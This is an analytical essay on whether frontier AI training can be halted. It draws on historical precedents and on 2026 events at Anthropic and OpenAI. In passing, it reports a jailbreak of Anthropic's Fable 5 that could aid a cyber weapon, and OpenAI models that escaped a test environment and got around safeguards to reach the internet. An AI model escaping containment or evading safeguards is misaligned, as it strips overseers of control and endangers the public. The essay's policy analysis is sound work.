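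A halt to AI training is harder to inspect than the closure of the gold mines was in 1942. Order L-208 allowed upkeep, so a closed mine might still have had its pumps running and a few people underground. But mining breaks rock and produces ore, and an inspector who came once a month could see whether there was more of either. If the owner cheated between visits, the government lost a month's labour and some supplies. Training leaves no comparable physical evidence. An inspector who arrives the day after a run ends may find only a file, or nothing if someone has moved it, so the checks have to be continuous. Meters can provide continuous checks, and one team can watch hundreds of them from an office, which nobody could have done with the gold mines.

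## Which past halts resemble AI more closely than mines and factories do?

Gold mines have almost none of the features that make AI training difficult to halt, so closing them in 1942 didn't show whether a government could deal with those features. Four later cases resemble AI more closely. Biologists stopped some experiments in 1974, and again in 2014, because of possible harm, though none had occurred. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep encryption software from leaving the country. In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, an industry whose main inputs are chips and electricity.

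### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut up DNA, the molecule that carries genes, and join pieces from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to join DNA, and worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it.

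The academy turned to Berg, and on 26 July 1974 he and ten others, including Baltimore, Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter didn't list projects or grant exemptions, so researchers had to decide for themselves whether an experiment counted. The signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

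The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from abroad, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". The next day, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted their provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The letter's signatories were divided. James Watson, one of them, called at the conference for the moratorium to end without the restrictions under discussion, and he and Cohen were among the four or five people who voted against the final statement.

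No law required anyone to stop, yet Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the moratorium was "universally observed". Both had helped to organise Asilomar, but there were no inspectors, so their evidence is presumably that no violation ever came to light. They could only have known about scientists who worked in the open. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and one of them said there that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. In the same years, the Soviet government was secretly setting up Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

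Most of the reasons the recombinant DNA moratorium held do not apply to AI. The scientists who could do the work belonged to a small profession, and their leaders knew one another. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold support. There was hardly any industry to object, since Herbert Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, until 1976.

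Publication also served much of the purpose of inspections. According to Fredrickson, a scientist's main reward was credit for a discovery, which required a full report that others could check. A biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have gained little until the results were published, which would have revealed the experiment. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a secret model by using it internally.

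Scientists learned little during the seven-month pause about how dangerous the experiments were because, as Fredrickson notes, they had given up the experiments that could have shown this. But the pause did lead to safer methods. At Asilomar, the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted using organisms too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and one group stayed up late designing such a virus. For some experiments, the NIH guidelines of July 1976 required bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside. An AI halt might similarly remove risk if researchers used it to build test environments that agents can't escape.

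Opponents of an AI halt can reasonably describe the episode as a false alarm. Berg and Singer concluded twenty years later that the people who had seen no risk were right, since scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The strict rules that replaced the moratorium also lasted much longer than it did, and were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. But Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, thinks it unfair to judge the scientists by what they learned later. The scientists gave up little by being cautious, since they delayed two types of experiment for seven months in a field with almost no products to sell. A halt to frontier training would affect companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

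The moratorium shows that a halt doesn't require a disaster, or even a licence if the people doing the work want to stop. It is a much less encouraging precedent where national security and secrecy are involved. Berg's letter could not restrain a government that wanted a weapon, and the open laboratories mostly policed themselves because they wanted to publish.

### The pause on gain-of-function funding

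Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In 2012 two teams caused alarm by reporting that they had made the bird flu virus H5N1 pass through the air between ferrets. The controversy led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

A second and longer halt began on 17 October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers who already had public or private funding to pause voluntarily. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites recent safety incidents at government laboratories. According to Relias Media's *Is It Safe?*, these included lapses in handling anthrax and bird flu at the Centers for Disease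 Control and Prevention. The incidents hadn't caused an epidemic, but they showed that even careful institutions could be careless with dangerous pathogens, and they helped prompt the pause much as battery fires helped prompt the grounding of the Boeing 787.

The pause covered very few projects. According to a Q&A from HHS, the US health department, the NIH initially identified 18 that might qualify and asked the scientists in charge to assess whether the pause applied to their projects. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later said that 21 had been stopped and that the agency had made exceptions for ten. The rules allowed exceptions for work urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

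The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them. It lasted more than eight times as long as the 135 days the FRONTIER Act allows before any renewal. Deciding what should replace a halt can take far longer than ordering one. The researchers were also still in the field when the pause ended. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two bird flu studies, said his team would now propose experiments it couldn't do during the pause, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

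The pause was effective because the government controlled funding for the research. An agency doesn't have to show a court that the danger is imminent before it declines to fund an experiment, so public funding served some of the purposes of a licence. But a privately funded laboratory could legally continue, and frontier AI is almost entirely privately funded. The government could hurt an AI company by no longer buying from it, but the company could keep training with other customers' money.

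Officials also had security reasons both to stop gain-of-function research and to continue it. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) says that these experiments may endanger people but also help the country prepare for pandemics. People make the same argument about AI models that can find security flaws. The government could exempt the virology projects it thought most useful and still achieve something by stopping the rest. A similar exception in an AI halt might exempt the training run that worried people most, because the most capable model is also the most useful to an army or a spy agency.

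The pause is therefore good evidence that a near miss can justify a narrow halt. It is little help in working out how to halt AI training that requires no licence, because the government used a form of control that it doesn't have over frontier developers.

### Encryption software as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the US State Department classed most encryption software as a munition, and anyone sending it abroad needed a licence. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreigners' messages, so officials readily approved only products with weak keys, typically 40 bits long.

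A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many values.

US export controls failed to keep strong encryption in the country. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so volunteers in Europe later bought a newer version in print and scanned thousands of pages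 into a computer.

Large companies were easier to restrain because they had more to lose. For years, American software firms complied with export controls by selling foreigners browsers and other products with deliberately weakened encryption. The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption to ordinary users, although anyone determined to get it could.

Export controls did not stop any American from writing encryption software or using it in the United States. National security was a reason for restraint, as in 1942, but only on foreigners' access. Officials also used export control law against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

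### Is a training run speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, did more lasting damage to the controls by challenging them in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one.

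The majority held that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The export rules required Bernstein to get permission before speaking. This is called a prior restraint, and American courts allow it only with strict safeguards. The rules set no firm time limit for deciding an application or an appeal, a defect central to Internet Library's summary of the case. They also kept would-be exporters out of court unless they claimed that the government had violated a constitutional right, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999).

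*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because the appeals court soon withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules on published source code, and the rehearing never took place. Another federal appeals court agreed that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the Constitution protects source code, but also said the government could regulate what code does if it had a strong enough reason. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

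This reasoning gives a company little right to finish a training run. Bernstein wanted to tell other people how his program worked, but a training run performs arithmetic inside a locked building and produces weights that nobody can read as an argument. Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes that even the majority in that case stressed that not all software is expression. If an order restricts conduct and affects speech only incidentally, a court usually asks whether it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. An order to stop a run because the model might escape control could probably pass that test.

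The company's best reply is that a model exists to produce text, so stopping its creation is like stopping a book before anyone has written it. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and spreading information are both speech. The strength of this reply would depend largely on why officials ordered the halt. If they feared that the model would explain how to make a virus, the company could say they were objecting to the model's words. That argument would be much harder to make if they acted because the model's agents had broken into another company's computers.

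Rules against publishing would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than rules against computing. A ban on releasing weights is a borderline case, but a ban on describing a training method is very close to the restriction that Bernstein successfully challenged. Some proposed halts would restrict research as well as large training runs, so their drafters should probably limit what people may do with chips and leave them free to write papers. The FRONTIER Act sets the kind of deadlines that the export rules lacked. It lets only some constitutional claims reach a court early, so a company might get to a judge sooner by making a free-speech claim than by disputing the facts.

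The history of encryption shows that governments struggle to contain software, and it suggests no way to contain AI weights that are already public. But it is a poor guide to halting the training of new models. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, so anyone who copied the program could use it. Someone who copies a frontier developer's training code still needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

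### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining also needs many chips. A mining machine combines a list of recent transactions with a trial number, runs the result through a fixed formula, and wins new bitcoins if the answer falls below a target. Nobody can predict which number will work, so the machine keeps guessing. Its hashrate is the number of guesses it makes per second. The hashrate of the whole network is many exahashes per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses).

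China's share of bitcoin mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before any ban, according to Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*. The authorities began closing bitcoin mines in May and June 2021 and imposed a blanket ban in September. They cited financial stability and energy conservation, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

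The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the world's hashrate before and after the crackdown.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The ban appeared to succeed completely at first. The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, and *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) takes this as a sign that Chinese miners stopped more or less simultaneously. But many miners already moved their machines across China every year to follow cheap hydropower, and they could also ship them to Texas. Over the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

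Bitcoin mining in the United States grew from 26 exahashes a second in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022, although not all of the new machines came from China. Kazakhstan took in many miners until power cuts and new taxes made it less attractive. The world's total had almost recovered by late December and set a record in February, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). China's ban had disrupted global mining for about half a year.

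A good deal of mining also continued inside China. In the Cambridge figures, its share rose from zero in August to 22.3% in September, the month of the blanket ban. In January it was 21.1%, or about 40 exahashes a second. The miners who stayed used off-grid electricity and spread their machines across small sites.

### How much of the Chinese data to believe

The figure of zero is almost certainly wrong because, as the Cambridge researchers point out, nobody could build that many hidden sites in a month. They think many miners kept working over the summer and disguised their location by routing their internet traffic through other countries, then grew confident enough to stop hiding it. Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mining, together appeared to have 9.2% of the world's hashrate in August and 5% in January.

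The world total is more reliable, because it is calculated from how quickly miners win bitcoins and doesn't depend on where they say they are. If China still had 46% of the old total when the world's hashrate fell by 38%, and mining elsewhere didn't change, then Chinese miners with 8% of the old total carried on. That gives them roughly 13% (8 ÷ 62) of what was left. This figure is probably too high, since China's share had been falling and mining in other countries had been growing. Even this estimate suggests that the ban stopped most Chinese machines for a while.

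The country figures come from only four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the winnings. Rauchs reported in July 2021 that those pools covered about 37% of the network. A miner who used another pool, perhaps to avoid notice, would not appear in the data.

Sales of mining machines are further evidence of mining in China, and they don't depend on internet addresses. Reuters reports that Canaan, a leading manufacturer, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Making and selling the machines there is still legal. Reuters also cites estimates from late 2025 that put China's share of global mining at 14% or at 15–20%. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) put it at 12.2%, third in the world, and attributed a small decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. Philpot works for a company that sells services to miners. These estimates also use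 different methods from Cambridge's, so the gap between 21% and 12% may not be a real fall.

### Why training is harder to hide than mining

Cryptocurrency mining machines guess independently, so fast links between them would add nothing. A miner who makes a thousandth of the world's guesses can expect about a thousandth of the rewards, whether the machines are in one building or forty. A secret mine can therefore be profitable however small it is.

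Pretraining can't be split up the way cryptocurrency mining can, because the chips have to keep exchanging corrections. A developer with a thousandth of the chips needed for a frontier run can't make a thousandth of a frontier model. The largest AI data centres are also far easier to find than the scattered sites that Chinese cryptocurrency miners used.

In other respects, bitcoin mining was easier to halt than AI training would be. Bitcoin mining chips can do nothing else, so an inspector who found one running had found a violation, whereas chips running in an AI data centre may be serving customers legally. If the government banned mining to save electricity, stopping three-quarters of the machines achieved most of that goal, but an AI halt has much less room for gaps.

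China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shows that a government can close a computing industry within weeks, without waiting for an accident. However, China did not think it needed mining for its defence, and the United States quickly took the largest share. American officials who oppose a unilateral AI halt expect China to gain in the same way if the United States stops. A government may also break its own ban. Philpot reports that Venezuela's hashrate rose by about 20% between March and June 2026, although the government reaffirmed a total ban in May, and that the state does most of the mining there.

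The cryptocurrency mining that continued in China after the ban was scattered among small sites, which is the worst arrangement for pretraining. Its survival suggests that post-training would be harder to halt than pretraining, because much of post-training can run on scattered machines using a model that is already public.

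## What happened when frontier AI work was stopped in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off access to its two most powerful models. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had chosen to postpone pretraining its next model. Both stoppages are more direct evidence about AI companies than the closing of a gold mine, though neither was the halt to all frontier training that some campaigners want.

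### Eighteen days without two models

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic said officials cited national security and ordered it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use, and reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

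The two sides disagreed about how badly the safeguards had failed. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the test had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared.

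Outsiders can't easily tell who was right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, and the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, which makes the order look partly like a punishment. But the partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to exaggerate the model's faults.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. HSF Kramer mentions no formal conditions, only that Anthropic worked with officials to address their concerns. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can tell which users are American, a future order of this kind might not cut them off too.

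### How far do export rules stretch?

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. It probably sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the published draft and comment period that ordinary rule-making requires. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

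Export controls fit a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. But when a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone would have affected the company's foreign staff but hardly any ordinary users.

Officials could instead treat a dangerous answer as the export. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, so some of the model's answers might qualify. That would be a reason to block those answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the answers, which was in dispute.

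The broadest interpretation is that using a model remotely is itself an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power, but it doesn't prove that they were right, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt.

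The restriction ended before any court had decided whether it was legal. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, filed a lawsuit. Such lawsuits are difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review, including the "arbitrary or capricious" test that Judge Feldman applied to the drilling moratorium. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

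The order hardly affected training. Anthropic described it as covering access to two finished models, so American employees could lawfully have begun pretraining a new one that evening, perhaps on chips no longer used to serve Fable 5's customers. The order could still have slowed work on later models, because foreign employees couldn't use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to write code or run experiments. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff might also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

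### Anthropic postpones its next model

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models but kept its existing models on sale. Pretraining had been due to start that month and was moved to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided the next models required better security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend) than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

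Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for concern.

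Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks would use up about 12–23% of the lead over China if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

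Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the delay matters much less. His group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably so small because research continues, and a run that starts in January can use a better method discovered in December. Amodei partly concedes this in a footnote quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, saying that smaller-scale research will let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". The two men may be measuring different things, since Amodei was presumably writing about when the next model would be ready and Lifland was estimating when AI would become dangerous.

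The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of AI development. Lifland projects that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second delay is presumably longer because the wait recurs with each new model.

### What are the chips doing, and who would know?

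Amodei wrote in a footnote that some of the chips will be used for smaller-scale research during the delay, which is the closest thing to an account of their use. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the computing power to post-train them. If so, the delay would be a normal part of the company's cycle, and the announcement alone can't rule this out.

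Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This is some evidence that the pause was more than a routine one presented as a safety measure, though the figures come from the company itself. If those people do useful safety work, the pause may remove more risk than a delay of two or three days suggests.

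In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that evaluators from METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". They could probably find out whether a large pretraining run had begun, but their main job is to assess safety. The public would learn of a broken promise only if one of them or an employee reported it.

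Investors have some power to punish a lie, since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and shareholders can sue over false statements. They didn't seem to mind the delay itself, as the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price.

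### How rivals responded

Amodei hopes that good behaviour will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, he says, job candidates and sometimes customers press its competitors to do the same. This is more plausible for a testing method than for a delay, because a competitor can gain customers by not delaying.

OpenAI responded the same day with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. The company called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow such self-improvement.

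In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a history of his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

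Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would still work if researchers found a way to train an equally good model with less computation. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models more capable through post-training. Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures.

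OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates a delay at OpenAI to September, after an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet. These may have been two pauses or parts of one. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says the company had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use.

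| Activity | Commerce Department's order to Anthropic | OpenAI's pause | Anthropic's own restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Not covered | Unclear | Next run delayed at least six weeks |
| Post-training | Not covered, though foreign staff lost access to two models | Reinforcement learning stopped on the most advanced models | No announced halt |
| Public access | Two models withdrawn worldwide | No reported change | Existing models still on sale, some launches postponed |
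| Internal use | Foreign staff barred from two models | Stopped for the most advanced models | 14-day wait before use in capabilities research |

### The five differences in practice

Neither Anthropic stoppage required a disaster. The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable 5's release because someone had demonstrated a jailbreak, and Anthropic delayed pretraining even though no incident had occurred. Export officials moved much faster than the FAA had with the 737 MAX, partly because they didn't have to prove that a disaster was imminent.

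The lack of a licence didn't prevent the June order either, because the letter itself created a licence requirement. By 26 June the government was in effect deciding who could use Mythos 5. Export law gave it no similar control over a training run by American staff in the United States, so the emergency powers proposed in Congress would still matter. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block the deployment of dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic did not get when the order blocked its model.

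The June order also shows that software can be easier to stop than a mine. Customers used Fable 5 through central servers and never held a copy, so Anthropic could withdraw it everywhere in an evening. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have achieved almost nothing. The November delay is a poor test of whether work would move abroad, because a company that stops by choice has no reason to evade the halt. But the company waited partly because weights are easy to copy, and it wanted better security before it had a more valuable model to protect.

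Security was a reason to stop both times. In June the government worried about what foreigners could do with an American model, as it had with encryption, so the order is weak evidence that officials would halt training at home. Officials also had a reason to end the restriction quickly, since a long ban could, in Rozenshtein's view, shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic accepted a delay that was short compared with the American lead over China.

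Compliance was easy to check in June because anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was no longer available. But customers can't tell whether Anthropic has started pretraining its next model. Power metering might help an inspector find out, but so far the method has worked only in simulations.

### Two episodes at one company

These two episodes are weak evidence of how other companies would behave, because Anthropic is unusual. It had been asking for regulation, and its dispute with the Pentagon gave it a strong reason to avoid another fight with the government. It obeyed the June order and chose the November delay, so neither episode shows what happens when a company refuses to stop or hides its work. Both were also less disruptive than a general halt would be, since the order lasted eighteen days and the November delay allows research and sales to continue.

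Anthropic's critics doubt that it deserves much credit for restraint. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

OpenAI's pause partly addresses the objection about relying on one company. The pause also involved reinforcement learning and internal use, which would be especially hard for outsiders to halt. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

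In June, the US government showed that it can act against a frontier model without a disaster or a new law, and the companies' own pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a slowdown. It is still hard to predict whether several unwilling companies would obey an order to stop training, because no frontier company has publicly faced one.
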